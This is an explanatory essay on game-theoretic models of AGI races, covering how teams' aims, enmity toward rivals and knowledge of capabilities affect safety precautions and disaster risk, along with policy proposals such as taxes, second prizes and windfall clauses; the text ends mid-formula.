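# How the intentions of competing teams affect an AGI race

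## What an AGI race is and what a team can intend

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the mental work people do, rather than only one kind of task, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Definitions differ in how capable the system must be. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, defines AGI as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. The public policy school UChicago Harris (2026) describes AGI as systems that match or outperform people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

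An AGI race is a contest between teams, which may be companies, laboratories or states, to build the first AGI. The standing worry is that the race will produce an unfriendly AGI, meaning one that harms people, either because its builders cannot control it or because they use it harmfully. Who is racing and what they want may affect this risk, depending on what "wanting" means here and how competition changes the way a team acts on what it wants.

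At the end of 2026, a handful of companies are in the race, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In September, Karpf judged Anthropic to be winning in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Chinese developers are harder to place because, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, both constraints on their industry and Beijing's policy priorities have led them to compete on other kinds of progress.

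### Why being first seems worth so much

Abraham and colleagues write that the first team to build AGI might gain influence over technical standards, access to new markets, geopolitical leverage and a military edge. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) assumes that the first AGI would dominate every field from automated research to weapons, and so sets the second team's payoff at about zero.

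The usual reason for expecting the winner to take everything is that AI can help build better AI, so a small lead grows instead of closing. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress had sped up drastically since about that summer, mainly for this reason. His report is good evidence that the field as a whole is moving faster, but weaker evidence that the leader is pulling away, since he describes the same thing happening across the industry. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) leaves open whether an early lead brings lasting dominance or only temporary gains, and Abraham and colleagues allow that a team in second place might even benefit from the leader's work. But teams act on the prize they expect, so they hurry just as much if they are wrong to believe that the winner takes everything.

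### Games, best responses and the contest function

In economics, a game is any situation in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Describing a game requires only a list of the players, their possible choices, and their payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values each outcome.

The model of Abraham and colleagues is about as small as a useful game can be. Two countries each choose a careful pace or a fast one, and the fast one puts less into limiting risk. Say that being first is worth 10 and being second is worth 2. Teams that choose the same pace have even chances, while a team that is fast alone has a 75 per cent chance of being first. If either team goes fast, both bear a cost of 1 for the danger. The expected payoffs, with Team 1's first in each cell, are then:

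| | Team 2 careful | Team 2 fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Team 1 careful** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Team 1 fast** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

(The 7, for instance, is three-quarters of 10 plus a quarter of 2, less 1.)

A best response is the choice that gives a team the best result, given what the other team does. If Team 2 is careful, Team 1 gets 7 by going fast and 6 by being careful, so it goes fast. If Team 2 goes fast, Team 1 gets 5 by going fast and 3 by being careful, so it still goes fast. Team 2 has the same payoffs, so it goes fast too. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which every team is making its best response. The only one in this table is for both teams to go fast and get 5 each, although each would get 6 if both were careful. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma.

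If the loss each team counts for a dangerous AGI rises from 1 to 3, a team that abandons shared care gets only 5, against 6 for staying careful, so careful play by both teams also becomes an equilibrium. Fast play by both remains an equilibrium because each team gets 3, while a team that slowed down alone would get 1. With this prize and these odds, the tipping point is a loss of 2. The two versions differ only in the size of this loss, which depends partly on each team's own values and beliefs.

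Tan doubts that the cost of danger can deter a team from going fast once a race is under way. As the table's right-hand column shows, when Team 2 is going fast, this cost is subtracted from Team 1's payoff whichever pace Team 1 picks, so its size doesn't affect which pace has the higher payoff. The two results are compatible because Abraham and colleagues study teams that can still choose whether to race, while Tan studies teams that take the rival's acceleration as given.

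Teams can end up in an equilibrium without calculating it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a process in which each team cuts its precautions a little in response to the others, and keeps doing so until further cuts gain it nothing.

In the table, the lone fast team's 75 per cent was simply an assumption. A contest function is a formula that works out such chances from what the teams put in. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, uses a standard one, named after the economist Gordon Tullock. For two teams it reads:

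chance that team 1 wins = x₁^α / (x₁^α + x₂^α)

Here x is the strength of a team's technology, which in Polborn's model rises as the team loosens its safety restrictions. The exponent α is the decisiveness of the contest, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. If team 1 is 10 per cent stronger than team 2, it wins 50 per cent of the time when α is 0, 52 per cent when α is 1, 72 per cent when α is 10 and 99 per cent when α is 50. Polborn proves that if decisiveness is high enough, every team drops its restrictions to the minimum, even if all of them fear catastrophe far more than they value victory.

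The first formal model of an AGI race, developed at Oxford in 2013 by Armstrong and colleagues, gave every team the same preferences and varied the intensity of rivalry for all of them at once. The team's goal became a variable only later, in a contest model developed between 2018 and 2020, which Naudé and Dimitri summarise in *'Artificial general intelligence', economic development and public policy*. Economists and strategists returned to the subject in 2025 with models by Polborn, Tan, and Abraham and colleagues. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that must split limited resources between speed and safety, and *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) analyses a series of games between states.

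### Five things that "intention" can mean

A team's intention is shorthand for the aims that govern the decisions of the people who run it. People still use the word "intention" for at least five different things.

In the simplest sense, a team's intention is what it tries to maximise. A win-first team maximises its chance of being first. A profit-first team maximises expected profit, and drops out if it expects to lose money by racing. A safety-first team would rather lose than noticeably raise the risk of disaster. If an extra data centre would slightly improve a team's odds of winning but cost more than the improvement is worth, a win-first team that can afford it will buy it, while a profit-first team will not.

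Teams also differ in how much they mind a rival winning. Armstrong and colleagues call this enmity and measure it from 0 to 1. At 0 a team is as happy with a rival's safe AGI as with its own, and at 1 it finds the rival's success as bad as a disaster. When Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", he is expressing enmity in this technical sense towards one kind of rival. A team that shares this view may feel much less enmity towards a nearby competitor.

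A team also weighs catastrophe against what it hopes to win. Polborn's example is Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project in the Second World War, who heard in 1942 that the bomb might ignite the oceans or the air. At first he thought it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run any chance of ending mankind. In Polborn's model, where losing the contest counts as 0 and catastrophe as −1, someone who thinks like that values winning at exactly 0. Compton later decided that he would stop the project if the calculated chance of destroying the earth was above about three in a million. If the bomb alone had decided who won the war, that limit would imply that he valued victory at about three-millionths of the loss from catastrophe.

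The simplest models cannot separate a team's enmity toward its rivals from the weight it gives to catastrophe. If a race can end only in a team's own success, a rival's success or catastrophe, a single ratio describes the team's preferences. An enmity of 0.5 on the scale of Armstrong and colleagues is equivalent to a prize worth 1 on Polborn's, and an enmity of 0.75 to a prize worth 3. A team that hates its rivals and a team that cares little about catastrophe will then behave identically. The two motives have different effects once there is a fourth possible outcome, in which nobody builds AGI. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* works through that case. Whether a team would rather hold off, provided its rival does too, depends on how likely catastrophe is and how the team rates catastrophe against victory, not on how much it would hate to lose.

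A team's beliefs about the danger are separate from its aims. Hans Bethe was convinced that the atomic bomb could not ignite the atmosphere, while Enrico Fermi, on the drive to the first test, joked that the chance was about ten per cent. This does not suggest that Fermi cared less about the world. Observers often confuse beliefs with aims because a team's conduct tends to reveal only the chance of disaster multiplied by how bad the team thinks it would be. A team that sees a 1 per cent chance of a disaster 100 times as bad as victory is good expects the same loss as a team that sees a 10 per cent chance of one 10 times as bad. The distinction matters because evidence can correct a belief but is much less likely to change a preference.

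In Compton's case, the limit of three in a million expressed a preference, and the calculated risk was a belief. The calculated risk came out slightly below the limit, so the project went ahead. Polborn calls that precision "pure fantasy", since the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had chosen the right model. Bomb designers did sometimes choose wrongly. The first American test of a hydrogen bomb with solid fuel, in 1954, released two and a half times the calculated energy because its designers had misjudged one of the fuel's ingredients.

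Finally, a team's stated aim may not be its real one. Amodei writes of Anthropic, "We have tried to prioritize caution over speed and prudence over profit." A safety-first team could say this sincerely, and a profit-first team could say it because it helps with recruits, customers or regulators. Karpf points out that Anthropic was then ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The statement could still be true, but alone it is weak evidence of the company's aim. Requests for regulation are just as ambiguous. Bueno de Mesquita, in the account by UChicago Harris, notes that a firm may favour common rules because they remove the pressure to give up safety to keep pace. With formal promises, there is also the question of whether anyone can hold the company to them.

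### Two routes to an unfriendly AGI

A team's intentions can lead to harm by making it rush. *Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper, explains how, using a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, the level of capability it can handle safely. The developer is safe as long as the frontier stays within the range. Testing can show the developer when the frontier is about to leave the range, and restraint means stopping there. Competition weakens that restraint and so makes testing much less useful, because a warning does little good if the developer will continue anyway.

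An AGI race doesn't require ill will. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, once the number of firms passes a critical point, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three researchers, explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

The other route to harm is a winner that controls its AGI but uses it badly. Naudé and Dimitri mention terrorists and dictators, and also the less extreme case in which only an elite benefits. More careful engineering doesn't solve this problem, since a dictator gains from an AGI that reliably obeys. The outcome depends on what the winner wants to do with its power, and a team's conduct during the race may reveal little about that. A team that takes great care to avoid accidents could still keep the proceeds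 for itself. Misuse by outsiders, such as a customer who gets help with a biological weapon, is more like the harm caused by haste, because it depends largely on what safeguards the developer took the time to build and test.

Fear that a rival will abuse an AGI can lead a team to risk a disaster itself. The rival's success looks nearly as bad to the team as a disaster, so cutting corners on safety to get there first begins to seem responsible. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions, so a harmful but well-controlled AGI never counts as a disaster. Its harm can appear only as enmity, which is the low value that the losing teams put on the winner's success.

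## Aiming to win compared with aiming to profit

Two teams can face the same costs and the same prize and still spend very different amounts, because one wants to win and the other wants to make money. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, work out the difference by treating an AGI race as an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research but only the winner gets the prize. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. With two teams, the chance that a given team wins is:

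chance of winning = a·x / (b + x + rival's x)

Here x is the amount of research a team pays for, and each unit costs c. The formula is the Tullock contest function with a decisiveness of 1 and two added parameters, a and b. The first, a, is the highest chance of success that the team's technology and skill could give it. The second, b, is the difficulty of the research. Because of b, even a team with no rival can fail, so a race may end with nobody building AGI.

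### Why only the strongest team invests

In Naudé and Dimitri's model, a win-first team must expect at least to break even, which limits its spending. Its expected profit is its chance of winning minus c·x, which falls to zero when the two teams' total research reaches a/c − b. The team therefore keeps adding research until the total reaches that level, which Naudé and Dimitri call the team's competition coefficient. A higher ceiling (a) raises the coefficient, while higher costs (c) or harder research (b) lower it.

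Suppose the leader's coefficient is 0.6 and its rival's is 0.5. Once total research reaches 0.5, the rival cannot add more without expecting a loss. The leader can and does, because more research always improves its chance of winning. Each addition pushes the total past the rival's limit, so the rival cuts back until the leader is alone at 0.6. Naudé and Dimitri generalize this result in Proposition 1, which shows that if all teams are win-first and must break even, only the team with the highest coefficient invests. The size of its lead doesn't matter, so a rival with a coefficient of 0.59 would also stay out. If several teams tie for the highest coefficient, any of them may invest, and their research adds up to that coefficient however they divide it.

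The lone investor gains nothing on average, because it has spent the whole expected value of the prize on trying to win it.

Naudé and Dimitri infer from this result that an AGI race is unlikely to have many competitors. They estimate that there are about half a dozen serious contenders, and note that Amazon, IBM and Google dominated American patent applications in machine learning. The estimate of the number has held up better than the names, since only Google of those three is among the leaders at the end of 2026. But Proposition 1 predicts a single team unless there is an exact tie, whereas several companies are spending heavily at once. Some may be after profit, have backers who will cover a loss, or expect to earn something without coming first. The model can represent each of these possibilities.

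### A leader that wants profit

A profit-first team stops when the next unit of research would cost more than it adds to the expected prize. Since each further unit improves its chance by less than the one before, it stops well short of breaking even. Its best response is:

x = √(a(b + rival's x)/c) − (b + rival's x)

In Proposition 2, a profit-first leader faces a weaker, win-first rival. If the leader alone would spend less than the rival's coefficient, the rival can enter without expecting a loss. The rival then adds research until the total reaches that coefficient.

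The following example applies the paper's formulas to illustrative values that are not in the paper. The leader has a ceiling of 0.8 and the rival has one of 0.7. For both teams, b is 0.2 and c is 1, so the leader's coefficient is 0.6 and the rival's is 0.5.

| Aims | Leader spends | Rival spends | Leader wins | Rival wins | Someone builds AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both win-first | 0.60 | 0 | 60% | 0% | 60% |
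| Leader profit-first, rival win-first | 0.0875 | 0.4125 | 10% | 41% | 51% |
| Both profit-first | 0.183 | 0.135 | 28% | 18% | 46% |

With no rival, the profit-first leader would spend 0.20 on research, win 40 per cent of the time and expect a profit of 0.20. Because that spending is below the rival's coefficient of 0.5, a win-first rival enters and raises the total to 0.5. The leader responds by cutting its research to 0.0875, and the rival settles at 0.4125. The rival, though weaker, is now about four times as likely to win as the leader, whose expected profit has fallen to about 0.01. If the win-first rival were as strong as the leader, it would drive the leader out of the race.

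In this example, the leader's aim affects whether the rival takes part, but the rival's own aim does not. If a win-first leader spends 0.60, the rival would expect to lose money no matter how much it spent, so it stays out whether it wants victory or profit.

At the end of their review of earlier work, Naudé and Dimitri write that there will be more competitors if the strongest firm maximises its chance of success rather than its profit. In Proposition 2 they conclude the opposite, because a profit-maximising leader invests less and therefore fails to discourage the weaker team. The algebra supports the proposition, so the sentence in the review must be a slip.

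The result also depends on the teams choosing their spending at the same time. If the profit-first leader could spend first, visibly and irreversibly, it would do best to spend 0.50, just enough to keep the rival out. It would then win 57 per cent of the time and expect a profit of 0.07, more than five times what it gets when both teams choose at once. A leader that can commit in this way behaves almost like a win-first team, although it cares only about money. Building a data centre that is expensive and hard to resell might be one way to commit.

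### From spending to danger

Naudé and Dimitri write in their abstract that the teams' intentions matter for the quality of the eventual AGI, but their formulas include no term for quality or care. Teams choose how much research to do but cannot make it safer, and disaster is not a possible outcome. Drawing a conclusion about unfriendly AGI from the table requires an added assumption about how often a finished AGI turns out to be unfriendly.

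If that share is the same whoever wins, disaster risk is proportional to the table's last column. A race between two profit-first teams is then the safest of the three, with a risk more than a fifth lower than in a race between two win-first teams. But it also has two active teams instead of one, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, more rivals can mean less care. A fairly small loss of care would cancel the benefit. For example, if an AGI built by a lone leader would be unfriendly 10 per cent of the time, the profit-first race becomes more dangerous than the win-first race when competition raises that figure above 12.9 per cent. For a race between a profit-first leader and a win-first rival, the threshold is 11.7 per cent.

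Which team wins could also matter. When a profit-first leader lets a win-first rival enter the race, most of the chance of success shifts to the weaker team. If that team is also more careless, the overall chance of AGI is a poor measure of the danger.

So the model supports a claim about spending and entry, and it does not settle whether the profit motive makes a race safer.

### When someone else covers the losses

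Proposition 1 relies heavily on the requirement that teams break even, and a modest subsidy is enough to reverse the result that only the strongest team invests. In the race where both teams are win-first, if the weaker team has a backer who will accept an expected loss of 0.05, or 5 per cent of the prize's value, it spends 0.40 and the leader spends only 0.20. If the backer will accept an expected loss of 0.075, the weaker team spends 0.60 and the leader drops out.

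A state might accept such a loss because it wants the military advantage more than the revenue. Investors might accept one by mistake. If they believe the weaker team's ceiling is 0.85 when it is really 0.7, they will fund research of 0.65 expecting to break even, and that also pushes the leader out. Heavy losses are therefore not good evidence that a team is win-first, because an overoptimistic profit-first team would have them too, and outsiders can't easily tell the two apart.

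If every win-first team had backers willing to bear any loss, the coefficient would stop mattering. Each team would spend whatever it could raise.

### Taxing the prize and paying for lesser results

Naudé and Dimitri propose taxing the winner more heavily the more dangerous its AGI is. The government scores the AGI's friendliness from 0 to 1 and sets the tax rate at 1 minus the score, so a team whose AGI scores 0.8 pays a tax of 20 per cent. For a tax rate t, the competition coefficient falls to (1 − t)a/c − b.

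In the example, a tax of 25 per cent cuts total spending by about a third and the chance of AGI by about seven percentage points, for all three combinations of the teams' aims. When both teams are win-first, for instance, the leader's spending falls from 0.60 to 0.40 and the chance of AGI falls from 60 to 53 per cent. The leader gives up when the tax reaches 75 per cent, and the weaker team gives up at a slightly lower rate.

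A win-first team does not care about profit, so a tax on the prize restrains it only if it has to break even, in which case a smaller prize justifies less spending. A win-first team whose backers will cover any loss is the hardest kind to discourage, and it would ignore the tax, while a profit-first team would still respond to it.

Linking the tax rate to friendliness should also encourage care. A team that raised its score from 0.6 to 0.8 would keep 80 per cent of the prize instead of 60. The model does not include this effect, because its teams cannot choose their scores. The tax also requires a government that can measure friendliness reliably and still collect money from a company with a dominant AGI, and a sufficiently bad disaster would leave nobody to collect it.

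The other proposal is a second prize, a reward for an advanced AI that falls short of AGI. Both teams can win it. If the prize is worth α and a team's research could give the team at most a chance d of ending up with this lesser result, the coefficient becomes (a + αd)/c − b, so every team has more reason to spend. In the example, suppose the second prize is worth half as much as AGI and d is 0.2 for both teams. When both are win-first, the leader's spending rises from 0.60 to 0.70 and the chance of AGI rises from 60 to 62 per cent. (Naudé and Dimitri's own formula would give 70 per cent, because it treats the value of the second prize as extra probability of AGI.) In the other two combinations, the chance of AGI also rises by two or three percentage points.

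Naudé and Dimitri acknowledge that a second prize, though meant to reduce danger, makes AGI more likely and public control more urgent. They expect the extra research to improve quality too, but nothing in their model supports this. The model also treats research towards the lesser system and research towards AGI as the same thing, so a second prize can't draw teams away from AGI towards a safer product, which is the most promising way it could help. For companies that sell today's AI systems, revenue is already something like a second prize, and in the model that revenue funds more racing.

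The tax and the second prize push spending in opposite directions, so the case for using both depends on the conditions attached to the prize money. Naudé and Dimitri suggest that governments pay the second prize through public procurement, by ordering AI systems that meet set requirements. A government might require that a system have limited autonomy or no goals of its own, or that its developers first test it in a virtual world isolated from the real one. Naudé and Dimitri take these ideas from the philosopher David Chalmers, who doubts that such isolation is possible. Procurement might also bring the teams into a single project, which would end the competition instead of changing its rewards.

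### People who pay to win

People rarely behave like a pure profit-first team, even when money is the only thing at stake. In the usual laboratory version of a contest, players buy tickets for one prize, and each player's chance of winning is their share of the tickets. This is Naudé and Dimitri's contest function with a ceiling of 1 and no difficulty. If n players care only about money and the prize is worth v, each spends v(n − 1)/n² in the Nash equilibrium. The first such experiment had two players and a prize of $8, so the equilibrium spending was $2 each.

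*Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 of these studies. In 28 of them players spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount, and the median excess across all 30 was 72 per cent. The excess seems to rise sharply with group size. In an experiment Sheremeta describes, Lim and colleagues found an excess of 30 per cent with two players, 61 per cent with four and 230 per cent with nine. Two win-first players who had to break even would exceed the profit-first amount by 100 per cent, so the pairs' spending fell between the levels expected from the two aims. The larger groups spent more than either aim would lead to, even with win-first players spending up to the break-even point. At these rates, four players together spend about 1.2 times the prize, and nine spend nearly three times as much as the prize.

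One explanation is that people value winning in itself. *Experimental comparison of multi-stage and one-stage contests* (Sheremeta, 2010) tested this by having groups of four play 30 rounds for a prize of 120, and then one round for a prize of zero. In the last round, participants knew they would have to pay for their bids and could win no money, but more than 40 per cent of them bid anyway. Those who bid more in that round also tended to bid more for the real prize, though the correlation was only 0.31. To explain the whole median excess of 72 per cent, the pleasure of winning would have to be worth 72 per cent of the cash prize.

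A taste for winning is probably not the whole explanation. Some players may have bid for a prize worth nothing because the experimenter asked them for a bid, or because they misunderstood the game. Confusion can also cause overspending, since a player who picks a number at random from a large budget will usually pick one that is too high. To test for this, Sheremeta ran a contest with an equilibrium bid of 22.5 and varied only the budget. Players with 60 to spend bid 29.3 on average, while players with 40 bid 21.0, slightly below the equilibrium. A smaller budget would not obviously remove a taste for winning, so confusion may explain the difference, although people may also spend more freely when they have more.

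In *Strategic Thinking in Contests*, Bruner, Cox and colleagues (2019) studied players' motives through the messages they wrote to each other. They put 188 students into teams of two, and each student sent their partner a suggested bid and a message defending it. Messages that stressed winning regardless of cost, such as "let's bet it all to make sure we win", were the largest robust predictor of high bids, and also predicted what students bid when playing alone. Bids for a prize worth nothing were a weaker predictor. Bruner and colleagues report that the link between these bids and ordinary ones was no longer statistically significant in an earlier experiment that also measured other possible causes, including impulsiveness. They suggest that some people enjoy winning only when there is something to win, which would make bids for a worthless prize a poor measure of the desire to win. This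 is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but players may also have written about winning to justify bids they had already chosen on impulse.

Wanting to win can even increase a team's profit. If the profit-first leader in the earlier example also valued victory itself at 72 per cent of the prize, it would spend 0.34 instead of 0.0875. Its win-first rival would cut its spending from 0.41 to 0.16, knowing that the leader would not back down. The leader's expected profit in money would rise from about 0.01 to about 0.05. Investors who want profit might therefore do better with a chief executive who wants to win.

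Laboratory experiments support the direction of the model's results more than their size. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) reports that players spend more when the prize is larger, that weaker players cut back against stronger ones, and that rewards along the way raise effort in contests with several stages. These findings fit the effects of the tax, the strong leader and the second prize, respectively. They do not confirm the much stronger claim that weaker teams drop out completely.

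It is less clear how far the overspending carries over to companies. Sheremeta reports that groups overspend even more than individuals, at least when each member decides how much to contribute. But in an experiment that Bruner and colleagues cite, pairs who could talk before settling their bids spent less than individuals did, and a company's board is arguably more like those pairs. The source of the money may matter too, since people who had earned their budget bid less than people who had received it from the experimenter. That is a little worrying for a race funded by investors. However, *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024) recounts earlier analyses of pooled data from 30 contests, which found that overspending first rose and then fell as budgets grew relative to the prize.

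In most of these contests, losers have no reason to care who won. Boosey and Brown changed this in *Contests with network-based externalities*, where one player's victory helped or harmed some of the losers. Players adjusted their spending in the directions theory predicts but still overspent considerably, in a pattern that suggests some people enjoy winning much more than others do.

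## How much a team minds a rival winning

The teams that lose an AGI race would have to live with the winner's AGI, so they may care a great deal which team wins. Armstrong and colleagues built their model around this enmity between teams and calculated how much less careful about safety it makes them.

### Trading safety for speed

In the model, each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AGI first. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing one.

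Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity. Every team has the same e, which leaves out races between one careful team and several reckless ones.

The size of µ determines how far carelessness can make up for a lack of skill. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 10, that seldom changes the order of the teams. If µ is 0.5, even the weakest team can beat a fully careful rival by being careless enough.

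If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, all n teams choose the same level of safety and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this lack of knowledge when they wrote, since organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Each extra win replaces a rival's success, worth (1 − e)s on average, with the team's own, worth s, so the team gains es. Against that, the team is now less safe in the races it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Cutting stops paying when the gain and the cost are equal:

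es/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

With two teams and a µ of 1, an enmity of 1 leads to a safety of 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. The race is completely safe up to an enmity of 0.5, but at 0.6 the risk of disaster is already 17 per cent. The safe limit falls as more teams join. Five teams with an enmity of 0.5 face a 60 per cent risk of disaster, and would have to lower their enmity to 0.2 to be completely safe.

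### What the teams know about each other

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', strong teams take more care than weak ones. With n teams and an enmity of e, a team with capability x chooses a safety of x/(en − e + 1), up to the maximum of 1. For two teams with an enmity of 1, that is half the team's capability.

When everyone's capability is public, only the gap between the top two teams, Δ, matters. Suppose the leader's safety is s and the enmity between teams is e. To overtake, the runner-up must be less safe than the leader by slightly more than Δ. It would then win with a safety of about s − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to it, so it gains by overtaking if es is greater than Δ. The leader prevents this by lowering its safety to Δ/e, where the runner-up no longer gains by overtaking. If the gap is 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 at an enmity of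 1 and 0.4 at an enmity of 0.5. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

For two teams and a µ of 1, the disaster risks are:

| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% |

Halving enmity lowers the risk in every row, but least when capabilities are private. In that row, the formula gives a risk of at least 33 per cent for any enmity above zero. A weak team that took more care would start losing to even weaker, less careful teams, so it has little reason to change. This minimum risk depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins.

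Armstrong and colleagues reach the uncomfortable conclusion that teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, including their own. Whether it is worse for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the race. At an enmity of 1 and a µ of 3, the risk is zero with no knowledge, 15 per cent with private knowledge and 30 per cent with public knowledge. With private knowledge, a careless team wins only if all the teams are weak, whereas with public knowledge one can win if the top two are close. Extra teams make it less likely that all are weak, so they can make a race safer when capabilities are private and skill matters a lot. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1 per cent with five.

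### Adding luck

Luck plays a larger part in real research than in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep that model's payoffs but sometimes let the team with the lower score win. Their contest function has a decisiveness parameter, m. The model of Armstrong and colleagues is the case in which m is infinite, so the team with the higher score always wins. At an m of 6, a team whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 65 per cent of the time.

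When the model includes luck, teams with private knowledge choose complete safety once enmity is low enough, so the remaining risk disappears. Including luck also weakens the warning about public knowledge. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge becomes more dangerous when m, the decisiveness of the race, rises above about 6. Advice on whether teams should publish their progress therefore depends on m, which nobody knows how to measure for AGI.

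One historical case is the race for intercontinental missiles. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the United States would accept that it was behind. The Americans believed they were behind and built faster. By 1961 they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case fits the prediction that a team which thinks it is weak will take more risks, although a count of missiles is a better measure of effort than of care.

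The two models lead to the same conclusion about enmity itself. Under all three assumptions about knowledge, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more enmity never makes a team choose more safety. They also find that in a highly decisive race, the danger can reach its maximum while enmity is still low.

They then drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions count. A losing team may run dangerous tests of its own before the race ends, as several AI companies now do at the same time. Each team's carelessness then adds less to the risk, because part of the danger comes from the other team. Suppose both teams' precautions count equally, neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, and µ is again 1. By their formula, in the limit where the higher score always wins, the risk rises from 50 to 75 per cent at an enmity of 1, and from zero to 25 per cent at an enmity of 0.5. The low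 risks in the earlier table therefore depended partly on counting only the winner's precautions.

### Laggards who gamble

All of these teams choose their level of safety once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study states that can also wait until they have learned how to make a technology less risky. They find that a state that has fallen behind usually waits. It gambles on the riskier technology only if enmity is high and it is close enough to the leader to have a real chance of winning.

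A much cruder calculation than theirs shows why it takes both. Say that if the laggard waits, the leader wins safely, which the laggard values at 1 − e. If it rushes out a risky version, it wins with probability w, causes a disaster with probability d, and otherwise still loses to the leader. Gambling then pays if:

e > d/(w + d)

If the laggard has a 20 per cent chance of winning and a 20 per cent chance of disaster, it gambles when its enmity is above 0.5. If it is further behind, with only a 5 per cent chance of winning and the same chance of disaster, it gambles only if its enmity is above 0.8.

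In the public-knowledge version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race is most dangerous when the teams are tied. But Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that when enmity is high and the laggard is capable, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up, because a state that understands the technology better can compete without taking large risks. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard stays cautious until it catches up. Anyone trying to make a race safer by slowing the second-placed team would therefore need to know how much that team minds losing.

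They also find that when competitors are holding back from the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer can tempt someone to use them, which cancels some or all of the benefit. For example, a laggard with an enmity of 0.4 and a 20 per cent chance of winning waits if rushing carries a 20 per cent risk of disaster. If researchers cut that risk to 10 per cent, the laggard rushes, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 10 per cent. A laggard with an enmity of 0.6 would rush in either case, so the same research halves the danger.

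### Promising to share the winnings

If teams cut corners because losing is so much worse than winning, one remedy is to narrow the difference. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI companies promise to give away a large share of any extremely large profits they later make. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

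The firms pledge a share τ of the prize to good causes. They may not like those causes as much as they like keeping the money, so the model has a second kind of enmity, d, towards the donations. At a d of 0, giving the money away is as good as keeping it, and at 1 it is as bad as a disaster. The firms then behave as if their enmity towards each other were:

e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

For example, two firms might have an enmity of 0.5, a µ of 1 and public capabilities. If they pledge half the prize to causes with a d of 0.2, their effective enmity falls to 0.28 and the disaster risk falls from 42 to 25 per cent. Each firm's expected payoff, averaged over winning and losing, rises from 0.44 to 0.58 despite the donations, because a disaster, which would leave it with nothing, is less likely.

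If the firms pledge everything, effective enmity is zero and no one has a reason to cut corners. In this example they would prefer such a pledge to none as long as d was below 0.56, so they would sign even if they disliked the donations slightly more than a rival's victory. Bova and colleagues find that firms gain more from signing when the race is more dangerous. To stop any firm from enjoying the safer race without pledging, the clause can take effect only once every competitor has signed.

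Firms promise to donate before the race, so the promise has to hold after they learn who is ahead. Bova and colleagues conclude that firms would have no incentive to leave partway through, but their own conditions give one to a leader that is far enough ahead. Such a leader can be completely safe without the clause, so the donations are a pure loss to it. In their main example, with two firms, an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 2, the leader is in this position 56 per cent of the time. Leaving would not raise the disaster risk in those races, but the leader would keep money it had promised to donate. Bova and colleagues also acknowledge that a firm with a transformative AI might be powerful enough to disrupt any legal attempt to collect the donations.

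### Racing without hostility

Sharing also works in the model of Abraham and colleagues, where neither country wishes the other any harm. The second country even gains from the first one's AGI. With A as the value of being first, B as the value of being second, x as the chance that a lone careful country comes first and c as the shared cost of danger, the game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

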